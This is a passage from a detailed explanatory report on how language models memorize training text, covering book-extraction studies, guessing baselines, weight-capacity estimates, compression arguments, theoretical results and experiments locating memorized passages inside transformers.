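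### Could a model guess the text?

A good language model can guess some text that it has never seen, because it has learned grammar, common phrases and an author's typical style. To measure how much it can guess, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test in two ways on text that the model could not have memorized.

The researchers first tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates that Llama 3.1 70B had largely memorized. Phi 4 was not trained on complete copyrighted books, so it should not be able to reproduce this one. They found extractable text in only four small parts of the book, all famous quotations that Phi 4 had very probably seen elsewhere, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

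They then tested the same Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta's training data ended. From the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they could extract only the copyright notice and popular quotations. Even with longer prefixes, the most probable of roughly 62,000 suffixes had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. The threshold for extraction was one in a thousand, about ten trillion times higher. Guessing therefore cannot explain the earlier Llama results, and the threshold almost certainly misses some memorized text.

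*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by a team that includes several of the same researchers, tries to measure how much the earlier method misses. The team paired each of four older books with a recent one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from the same series. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any suffix in the new book became the threshold for the old one. The team first had to remove quotations of older works from the new books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had memorized.

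The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of Coates's essay collection, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold depends on a single comparison book, and a different book might have produced a higher one. But when the researchers required probabilities 100,000 times higher, the shares fell only to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

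Much of this text could not realistically be extracted by sampling. A 95% chance of producing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% if they allowed small differences. They therefore propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if its probability is too high to be explained by guessing and someone could realistically obtain it.

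The larger figures are based on a loose definition of "memorized". A 50-token suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ averages about 38% per token (geometric mean). That is good evidence that training on the book left a trace in the weights, but someone without the book could not reliably reconstruct the passage from that trace. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition requires that a near-exact copy can be reconstructed, so 12.3% and 18.7% are much safer figures for that book, although a better extraction method could raise them.

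The difference may also matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will find a copy inside a model only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic.

### Text assembled from other sources

A model might also reproduce a passage from a book that its developer never used for training, because the same words appear elsewhere in the training data. The Llama study found likely examples in two parts of *Beloved*, which the seven largest models it tested, from several companies, had all memorized. Both parts contain famous lines that many websites quote, so a model that reproduces only those parts may not have been trained on the novel itself.

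In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can complete passages exactly without having been trained on them. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on educational web pages and collected the passages that each model completed exactly. Then they deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages.

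The 40% figure is weaker evidence against inferring training data from output than it first appears, because it applies only when Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of the whole 50-token passage. A version that differed by a comma stayed in. When they also removed every stretch of text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the figure fell to about 1%. They checked a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one in the original training data. Under the strictest filter, the passages that remained were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had come up with a passage by itself. The suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual length, which makes such completions easier.

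*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a model of about a billion weights and suggests a likely reason for the high first figure. Many of the passages its model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* criticizes Liu and colleagues for treating passages as unseen when near-copies remained in the data. The two papers disagree mainly about what it means for a text to be "in" the training data.

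Scattered quotations are a poor explanation for a whole novel, because they would have to cover nearly every sentence, including the dull ones, and the model would have to put them in the right order. There is no need to speculate about Llama 3.1 70B, because the complete book was in Books3. The commercial models' training data is secret, but the long passages are strong evidence that it included the text in some form. The passages don't show whether the text came from a purchased copy, a pirate library or a website that had posted the chapters.

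Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies alone. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half of the tokens in each version with random ones, in different places each time. After brief further training on these versions, even a model with half a billion weights could complete the original exactly, although no single training document had contained it intact. A model's weights can therefore encode a work even if the developer searches the training data and finds no exact copies of it.

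## How many bits of training data a model can hold

Extraction experiments test one passage at a time, and nobody can run them on every document a developer used. Another approach is to measure how much information the weights can hold in total and compare it with the size of the training data. This capacity is usually given in bits per parameter, the amount of information about particular data that a model stores divided by its number of weights. The best-known estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B could hold less than 1% of its training data, which would still be many thousands of books.

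### Prediction as compression

These measurements rest on an old result in information theory that any program that predicts text can also compress it. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, an encoder can record that token in −log₂ p bits, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, one with a probability of 0.001 takes about ten, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015. The bits for successive tokens add up, so the number of bits needed to record a suffix is −log₂ of its extraction probability.

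The technique is called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. In an example from Delétang and colleagues, the first letter of "AIXI" has a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. It divides that interval among the possible second letters, keeps the part for "I", from 0.09 to 0.36, and so on. Finally it writes down a binary number, here seven digits long, that identifies the last interval. Probable text leaves a wide interval, which a short number can identify. To recover the text, a decoder runs the same model, repeats the divisions and reads off the letters.

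The decoder needs the model, so a fair comparison must count the weights as part of the compressed file. The table shows how this changes the results for one gigabyte of Wikipedia, at two bytes per weight. Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind, and gzip is a standard compression program.

| Compressor | Compressed size, weights not counted | Compressed size, weights counted |
|---|---|---|
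| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

With its weights included, Chinchilla turns one gigabyte into 140. A model of this size saves space only on terabytes of data.

Good compression alone is not evidence of memorization. Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed small pieces of photographs better than PNG, a format designed for images, and it is unlikely to have seen any of those photographs. A model can compress a text well because it has memorized that text or because it has learned what similar text usually looks like. A measure of memorization has to subtract the second effect.

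### The 3.6-bit estimate

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, do this with a second model, the reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. They define what a trained model has memorized about an item as the further saving it offers:

unintended memorization = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

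The encoder uses whichever of the two models gives the item the higher probability. Suppose the reference model needs 140 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 10. The trained model then holds 130 bits specific to that passage. The team calls everything else generalization. In their example, a training item contains the problem 2¹⁰⁰ and its 31-digit answer. A model that outputs those digits may have memorized them or may have done the multiplication. If the reference model can also do the multiplication, it too needs few bits for the digits, so the measure records little memorization in either case.

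This measure counts partial memorization and needs no cut-off such as 50 matching tokens, but its accuracy depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's data. If both models had memorized a passage, the measure would treat it as generalization.

Random strings avoid this problem. The team drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704 bits. Such strings have no grammar or common phrases to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored something about that string.

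The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the total number of memorized bits stopped rising, and the researchers took this plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits (3.65 bits per weight), enough for some 36,000 strings. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight, and capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of weights.

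Each weight in these models used 16 bits, so the memorized data accounted for less than a quarter of the file. Using 32 bits per weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

The 3.6 figure is a lower bound on what the weights could hold, because training does not necessarily find the best values for them. The figure also varies with the task. In a similar test with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reported about 0.78 bits per parameter.

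*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because they trained models too briefly and did not tune the settings enough. In its tests, the number of random facts a small model could memorize grew exponentially with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. But the largest dataset had only 49,920 facts. The vocabulary also grew with the number of facts, as did the table of weights that represents it, and the paper's main parameter count leaves out that table.

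The largest model in the 3.6-bit experiment also had only about 20 million weights. Applying the figure to a model with 70 billion weights means extrapolating to one about 3,500 times larger.

### When the data outgrows the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages of web text, after carefully removing duplicates. When the dataset was very small, a model given the first half of any training passage returned the second half exactly. As the dataset approached the model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting new text, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded that capacity. This pattern is called double descent. The team suggests that a model that can't store every passage has to use the same weights for what many passages share, and so learns general patterns.

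With enough data, the models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that when a dataset is large enough and has no duplicates, generalization explains every successful extraction. This conclusion applies to short passages that each occur once, so it does not contradict the extraction of books and licences, which occur many times in real training data.

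Models also memorize some passages far more than the average. In a model with 20 million weights, trained on more text than it could hold, the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. The model could output one Japanese passage in full when given a single token. Of the twenty most memorized passages, 17 contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the dataset was mainly English. None of them was a duplicate, so a passage doesn't have to be repeated in the training data to be memorized.

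A model can also retain too little of a passage for anyone to extract it but enough to reveal that the passage was in the training data. The researchers tested this with membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a given text was in its training data. The method scored 0.97 on some models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even though the researchers could extract nothing from them. For current models, which train on at least 100 tokens per weight, the researchers' formula predicts that the method does no better than guessing on an average passage.

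### Two bits of factual knowledge

A year earlier, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had reported a capacity of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They drew every fact from a list of known length, so they could calculate how much information it carried. A birth city from a list of 200 carries 7.6 bits, and all the facts about one person come to about 48 bits.

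Each kind of fact in the biographies had 50 sentence templates, and the sentences came in random order, so a model almost never saw a biography written the same way twice. It got credit for knowing that the fictional Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996, but not for remembering a particular sentence about it. Allen-Zhu and Li write that this kind of storage "isn't word-by-word memorization".

The 3.6-bit figure measures storage of exact sequences in which no token is predictable from general knowledge. The 2-bit figure measures storage of facts, which the model can state in any words, and excludes whatever else it retains from the biographies.

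Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts, so it matters whether a model stores text or only the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain combined. Their estimate does not show that the model could hold the text of those works.

Models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge from the same 100 exposures. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, comparable to starting every Wikipedia article with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. How much a model stores therefore depends on its size, how often the material appears, and what other data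 it is trained on.

### The argument from file size

These figures make it possible to check a common-sense objection, that a weights file is far too small to contain the training data. A similar argument about image models came up in the litigation over Stable Diffusion. For a language model, assume 70 billion weights, 3.6 bits per weight and 15 trillion training tokens, the amount that Morris and colleagues cite for a Llama 3 model:

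70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 gigabytes

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

At about four characters per token, 15 trillion tokens are roughly 60 terabytes of text. If all of it compressed to 8.3% of its original size, as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, it would still take up about 5 terabytes, some 160 times the model's estimated capacity. Even if all 16 bits in every weight stored training data, which is the most any training method could achieve, the file would hold only 140 gigabytes, about a thirty-fifth of what is needed, so the weights cannot contain all of the training data in recoverable form.

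But 0.017 bits per token is an average, and a model can use more of its capacity on some texts than on others. A novel of 100,000 words is about 600 kilobytes of plain text, or 50 kilobytes when compressed at Chinchilla's rate. About 630,000 such novels would fit into the model's capacity of 31.5 gigabytes. If only 1% of that capacity were available for novels, it could still hold about 6,300.

These numbers assume that the other weights supply the general knowledge of English needed for such compression, and that novels compress as well as Wikipedia, whose repetitive markup probably helps. Even without compression, the full capacity would hold about 52,000 novels. These are estimates of what could fit, and no one has shown that any model holds that many.

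Lack of space also does not explain well which books a model memorizes. At 50 kilobytes each, the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would need about 10 gigabytes, a third of the estimated capacity. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and very little of most other books tested. File size therefore rules out the claim that a model stores everything it was trained on, but it doesn't show whether the model stores a given work.

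Rights holders cannot rely on the average either. *Scholarship*, a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, discusses the 3.6-bit estimate and argues that a general likelihood of memorization does not prove that a model copied a particular plaintiff's work. It cites a 1969 American appeal decision that refused to infer from probability alone that the defendant had sold a certain tyre. The post proposes requiring plaintiffs to show an infringing output. That is stricter than the technical question requires for someone with access to the weights, who can calculate the work's extraction probability without generating any text.

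### The blurry JPEG

The best-known description of a language model as a compressed copy is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. It begins with a Xerox photocopier that altered a floor plan. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three because the machine had saved space by storing one image for labels that looked alike. Chiang then imagines compressing the whole web onto a server with 1% of the necessary space. Most of the information would survive in some form, but "if you're looking for an exact sequence of bits, you won't find it".

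The comparison fits the overall quantities, because the weights are too small to hold all the training data. Most of the detail is lost, and the model fills the gaps with something plausible. Chiang explains chatbots' false statements as the result of this gap-filling, equivalent to the wrong room sizes. The comparison also allows for generalization, since the best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. More recently, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is a form of lossy compression, in which a model keeps the information that helps it predict text and loses the rest.

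The JPEG comparison does not, however, accurately describe every text in the training data. Researchers had extracted exact sequences from GPT-2 more than two years before the essay appeared. Sag's objection to the MP3 comparison also applies here, since a JPEG loses detail more or less evenly and a language model does not. The photocopier is the closer analogy, because everything it printed looked sharp, and people could tell which numbers were right only by checking the original.

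Arithmetic coding helps to explain the unevenness. A complete archive of the training data would consist of the weights and a code that corrects the model's predictions wherever the actual text differs. Developers distribute only the weights, so the exact wording is lost for most documents, which would need a long code. A memorized passage would need almost no code. A 50-token suffix with an extraction probability of 50% needs one bit, while 50 tokens of ordinary Wikipedia text would need about 140 bits at the rate Llama 2 7B achieved.

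### Prompts shorter than the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the idea of compression into a test for individual texts that lawyers and judges could follow. Their adversarial compression ratio compares the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly:

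ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

They count a training text as memorized if its ratio is above 1, reasoning that a prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all of it. They find the prompts with the kind of automatic search that later got Llama 2 13B to produce Jalen Brunson's 2026 remark.

By this test, the research model Pythia 1.4B had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations, and larger models had memorized more of them. Pythia 1.4B had also memorized some sentences from Wikipedia, mostly ones that appear repeatedly on the web. The program never found a shorter prompt for random strings of tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained.

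The test's weakness is that tokens carry different amounts of information. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry almost 16 bits, while a good language model can encode a token of ordinary English in only about 3. An odd-looking prompt of a few tokens could therefore carry enough information to specify a longer sentence that the model has never seen. This may explain the Brunson result. The random strings are a weak control because their tokens carry as much information as those in the prompt. The news sentences are a better control, but they show only that this search failed on these models.

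Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for a stricter threshold than 1. One option they mention is to require a higher ratio than another language model, not trained on the text, achieves when compressing it. This would account for how predictable the text is, as Morris and colleagues' measure does, but would remove much of the simplicity that was meant to make the test useful in court.

### When accurate learning requires memorization

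Capacity limits how much a model can memorize but does not explain why it memorizes. One possible reason is that some tasks cannot be learned well without memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows this mathematically for classification, where a model learns to label examples such as photographs. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model predicts it correctly after training on the full dataset but probably would not if that example were left out.

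The argument depends on rare cases. Photographs of birds include many species, angles and backgrounds, and a large dataset will contain only one example of many of these subgroups. Remembering that example helps if the subgroup is common enough to appear again, and is useless if the subgroup is too rare. A learner that has seen only one example cannot tell whether the subgroup is common enough, so it has to memorize examples of both kinds to do well on the more common ones.

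In Feldman's calculation, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

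*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from labels to entire examples, which contain much more information. In one of its tasks, the examples are long strings of zeros and ones that belong to different groups. Each group has fixed values at certain positions, and the rest are random. The learner has to identify which group a new string belongs to. If its training data includes only one string from a group, it cannot determine which positions are fixed, so it has to store most of the string, including the random part.

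Brown and colleagues proved that any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy on such tasks must store a constant fraction of the information in its training data, whatever algorithm it uses. For a simplified version of next-token prediction, they proved that such a learner must store a large subset of the examples almost completely. Their measure of stored information excludes anything that follows from the general pattern of the data. Morris and colleagues based their definition on this measure.

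It is unclear how far these proofs apply to real language models. They assume that the groups are unrelated, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification, since in language, knowledge of one subject often helps with another. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes it as unclear whether the results extend to typical datasets. The need to memorize also shrinks as examples accumulate, and in some of the tasks, a learner with enough data could use an exponentially smaller model.

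Both proofs concern rare examples, like the Japanese and Hebrew passages that a small English model memorized. They fit *Harry Potter* less well, because it probably appeared many times in the training data. Storing the book does improve a model's predictions whenever the same sentences come up again, and training rewards that. But neither proof implies that a model must be able to recite a popular novel to predict other English text well.

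## Where a memorized passage is stored in a language model

An extraction experiment shows that a model's weights encode a passage, but not which weights encode it. Localization experiments try to find those weights, usually by altering parts of the network and checking whether the model can still recite the passage. Researchers have found small components that a model needs to recite at all, but no set of weights that holds one naturally memorized passage and does nothing else. Several experiments suggest that such a set usually doesn't exist.

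### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in two steps in every layer. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "she" can reflect the name it refers to. Then a feed-forward layer processes each token's numbers separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

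Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work like a lookup table. Half of a layer's weights form "keys" and the other half form "values", with one value for each key. The layer multiplies the token's numbers, x, by each key k, replaces negative results with zero, and uses the results to decide how much of each value v to add to its output:

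output = max(0, x · k₁) v₁ + max(0, x · k₂) v₂ + …

The better x matches a key, the more that key's value affects which token the model predicts next.

To find out what the keys match, the team sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training texts that best matched each key, and they found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows. In the upper layers, some values favoured a particular next word. One favoured "part", which was the actual next word in 46 of the 50 texts that best matched its key. One of those texts ended in "owing in large".

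The keys in this "key-value memory" experiment responded to patterns that many texts share, rather than to single passages. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's top prediction for the next token differed from the top prediction of every value in it. If a model stores a memorized passage this way, it probably does so as a combination of many entries that it also uses for other texts.

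### An early attention head in GPT-Neo

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for memorized passages in the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million weights in 12 layers. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens each from The Pile and gave the model the first half of each. It reproduced the second half exactly for 442 passages and made a mistake within about the first ten tokens for another 12,422. The paper's examples of memorized passages are newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and web-page code, so the findings may not apply fully to literary prose.

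The researchers compared memorized passages with other passages using gradients, which measure how much the model's error on a passage would change if a given weight changed slightly. Memorized passages had larger gradients in the lower layers than other passages did. One attention head, head 2 in layer 1, stood out. As a check, the researchers tried to stop the model from reciting memorized passages by retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as retraining all the weights, but retraining a random 0.1% did not work.

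The head attended most to the rarest tokens in the prefix. In a sign-up form for a political newsletter, these included "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended to punctuation and common words. The correlation between a token's frequency and the head's attention to it was −0.97. Rare words identify a passage far better than "of" or a comma. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine the rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest of the passage, but they did not test this.

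They tested how much individual tokens matter by replacing each token of the prefix in turn with a random one. Changing "email" in the newsletter form, about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, reduced the number of correct tokens from 50 to 5. When a replacement disrupted recall, the model usually continued with something else plausible, in this case a description of the newsletter. But on average, replacing a token disrupted memorized passages less than other passages, so recall does not usually depend on a single word.

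The evidence for this particular head comes from one small model. The researchers also tried activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another, and the results pointed to other components. Even the gradients showed memorization spread over many layers, with a peak at this head.

### Planted sentences

Such results are hard to check, because nobody knows where a model stores a passage it memorized in ordinary training. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) therefore created cases where the location was known. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a small share of the feed-forward weights at random, froze all the other weights, and trained the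 model until it could recite the sentence. Then they tested whether five localization methods could find the weights they had picked.

The best method learned an on/off switch for every neuron (here, one key and its value) and turned off as many as it could while the model still reproduced the sentence. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select only that many, it found about half of them. When it could select 0.5% of all neurons, it found between 68% and 94% of those storing the sentence, depending on the model. Random selection would have found 0.5% of them. Localization methods can therefore find a sentence that has a definite location, but this sentence had one only because the experimenters froze the rest of the model.

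To test passages that models had memorized during their original training, the team switched off the neurons that a method had picked for one passage and measured what the model forgot. They didn't retrain the model because retraining can suppress a passage by changing weights that had little to do with storing it. The table shows the effect of switching off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer of Pythia 6.9B except the lowest. Accuracy is the share of the suffix's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

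| How the neurons were chosen | Loss of accuracy on the chosen passage | Loss of accuracy on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| On/off switches | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Gradient-based method | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| At random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The neurons clearly mattered more to the chosen passage than to the others, but no method removed that passage alone. In the largest GPT-2 model, switching off the neurons for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether their methods were imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. They noted that some web pages collect quotations from many books, which might explain why literary texts would share neurons.

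They also found that switching off neurons spread over 47 layers erased the passage much more effectively than switching off the same number in a single layer. The exception was the lowest layer, where switching off neurons also damaged all the other memorized passages.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted data under more realistic conditions. The researchers continued training two models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of fictional people. The ordinary text could change any weight, but the details of each group of people could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network. The researchers then ran three existing methods for removing information and checked whether they changed the weights that stored it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.515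 for email addresses in the smaller model. A method that was given the weights to change scored 0.915.

This result counts heavily against the idea that one can find stored data by seeing which changes make a model stop producing it. It is weaker evidence about dedicated localization methods like the on/off switches, which the team did not test. The details were also short facts that the models gave in answer to questions, not long passages. Boglioni and colleagues also object to the common practice of treating the weights that one localization method picks as the true location and grading other methods against them, because this shows only whether the methods agree.

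### Two models, with and without the text

Researchers can also study where a text is stored indirectly, by comparing a model that has seen the text with a nearly identical one that has not. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, made such pairs from saved copies of Pythia models. They continued training both models in each pair on the same data, but inserted some new texts into the data for one of them. The new texts were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after The Pile was compiled.

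A single exposure had little effect. After a text appeared once in a batch of 128 training examples, the model with 6.9 billion weights could recite about 12 tokens of it at most, on average. Models adjust their weights after each batch, so one text counts for even less in the batches of 1,024 used in Pythia's original training. Later tests used 20 exposures per text for a model with 2.8 billion weights and 40 for one with 160 million. Both could then recite longer stretches, and the larger model recited more despite having half as many exposures. These numbers are not thresholds, because copies saved later in training, which predict all text better, memorized longer stretches from the same number of exposures.

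The researchers also scrambled the words of each text and repeated the test. In most cases, the models memorized the scrambled versions less well, which would be expected if a model uses its knowledge of English to store a text. If it stored each text as a separate record under a unique label, scrambling should make little difference, or even help, because strange combinations of words make good labels.

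The model that had never seen the texts predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly, so those tokens did not have to come from memory. In another test, the team replaced the internal states for parts of the prefix with states from unrelated text, and many of the recited tokens stayed the same. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket and not on the prefix that had triggered the recitation. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model may memorize only some of the tokens in a passage and predict the rest as it would in any other text.

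Finally, they transplanted internal states from the model that had seen the texts into its twin. States from a single layer could make the twin produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. The team then tested whether the successful transplants still worked when the twin computed the next step with its own attention or feed-forward weights, which were trained only on other text. In most layers, more than half did. In a few early layers, only about 30% did, and the team thinks these layers probably store some of the memorized information.

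These results are good evidence that recitation relies on general language ability, but the model that had not seen the texts could not produce three-quarters of the tokens. The two models started from the same weights, and their training differed in little besides the inserted texts, so the information needed for those tokens must lie in the difference between their weights, however widely that information is spread. The transplant experiments used only the model with 160 million weights.

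### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

How much of a passage a model has to store also depends on the passage. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models can complete exactly from a 32-token prefix into three categories. Recitation covers passages that occur more than five times in the training data, as many software licences and prayers do. Reconstruction covers passages that follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered list, so a model could complete them without having seen them. Recollection covers all the others.

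Recitation accounted for most of the passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the passages in the model with 70 million weights to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion. Larger models thus appear better at retaining rare text, though some of that text may be less rare than it looks. The recollected prose often came from legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect the model had seen the same text elsewhere in a slightly different translation or with different numbering.

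Huang and colleagues examined the low-frequency passages that the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce. About 54% followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording. The rest were number sequences, repetitions or combinations of common patterns. These findings don't cast doubt on the memorization of popular books, which counts as recitation in this scheme.

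### Starting a recitation and storing its words

If switching off a component stops a model from reciting a passage, the recitation depends on that component, but the passage may be stored elsewhere. Similarly, cutting the wires to the buttons on Cooper and Grimmelmann's jukebox would silence it, but the music would still be on the records.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight in several Pythia models had contributed to learning 32 recited and 32 recollected passages per model. In the model with one billion weights, setting about two in every 100,000 weights to zero stopped exact recitation of the passages and made the model's predictions for other text only slightly worse.

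Most of those weights were in the attention layers, and in models with up to one billion weights, disabling a single early attention head had the same effect. Because disabling that head stops the model from reciting dozens of unrelated passages, the head cannot be where any one of them is stored. Eichin and colleagues describe it as a shared mechanism for memorization. It may help the model recognize what it is reading, much as the head in GPT-Neo that attends to rare words does. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, a 2026 study of Pythia and GPT-2, also reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses recitation.

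Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to separate the start of a recitation from its continuation. They shortened the prefixes of memorized Wikipedia passages until the same small GPT-Neo model no longer continued with the original text. At that point, one more token of the original could make the model resume the passage. They then searched for the smallest set of connections between components, called a circuit, that controlled what the model did next.

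Researchers found a circuit of 141 connections that starts a recitation, about 0.4% of the total, and another of only 14 that continues it. Disrupting the first circuit also stopped recitations already under way, cutting the rate at which the model chose the memorized token from 97% to 12%. The second circuit had much less influence on whether a recitation began. Disrupting either circuit also prevented recitation of computer code and general web pages, but activating them was much less effective at causing it. This is consistent with the circuits helping to trigger recitation while the words are stored elsewhere.

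Lasy and colleagues hypothesize that memorization combines a compact trigger with a more spread-out store, but their evidence for the trigger has weaknesses. The circuits failed when the researchers disrupted them by methods other than using specially matched pairs of texts. Many of the examples were also formulaic biographies of athletes, where a model could predict a token such as "hockey" after "is a Pakistani field" without having memorized a particular article.

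*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a similar division of roles, in which attention heads convey which sequence the model is reading and the feed-forward layers use this to retrieve what comes next. In a further test by Huang and colleagues, models could memorize new texts even when the attention heads were frozen. Other weights must have stored the texts in that case, which is consistent with this account.

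### Weights shared with other text

Eichin and colleagues calculated how single training steps, at different stages of training, would affect memorized passages. The steps that taught the model a passage had their strongest effect in the lower layers and the feed-forward layers. For recited passages, training on other text pushed the same lower layers in the opposite direction, so the model gradually lost the passage unless it appeared again in the training data. This is indirect evidence that recited passages share weights with other text, and it helps to explain why duplication matters so much.

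This interference affected recollected passages much less. They could still have shared weights with other texts, because two texts can rely on the same weights without conflict if the changes that help one have no effect on the other. The interference was also weaker in larger models, which may be one reason they memorize more. These are estimates from simulated training steps, because the Pythia developers did not publish everything needed to retrace the real ones.

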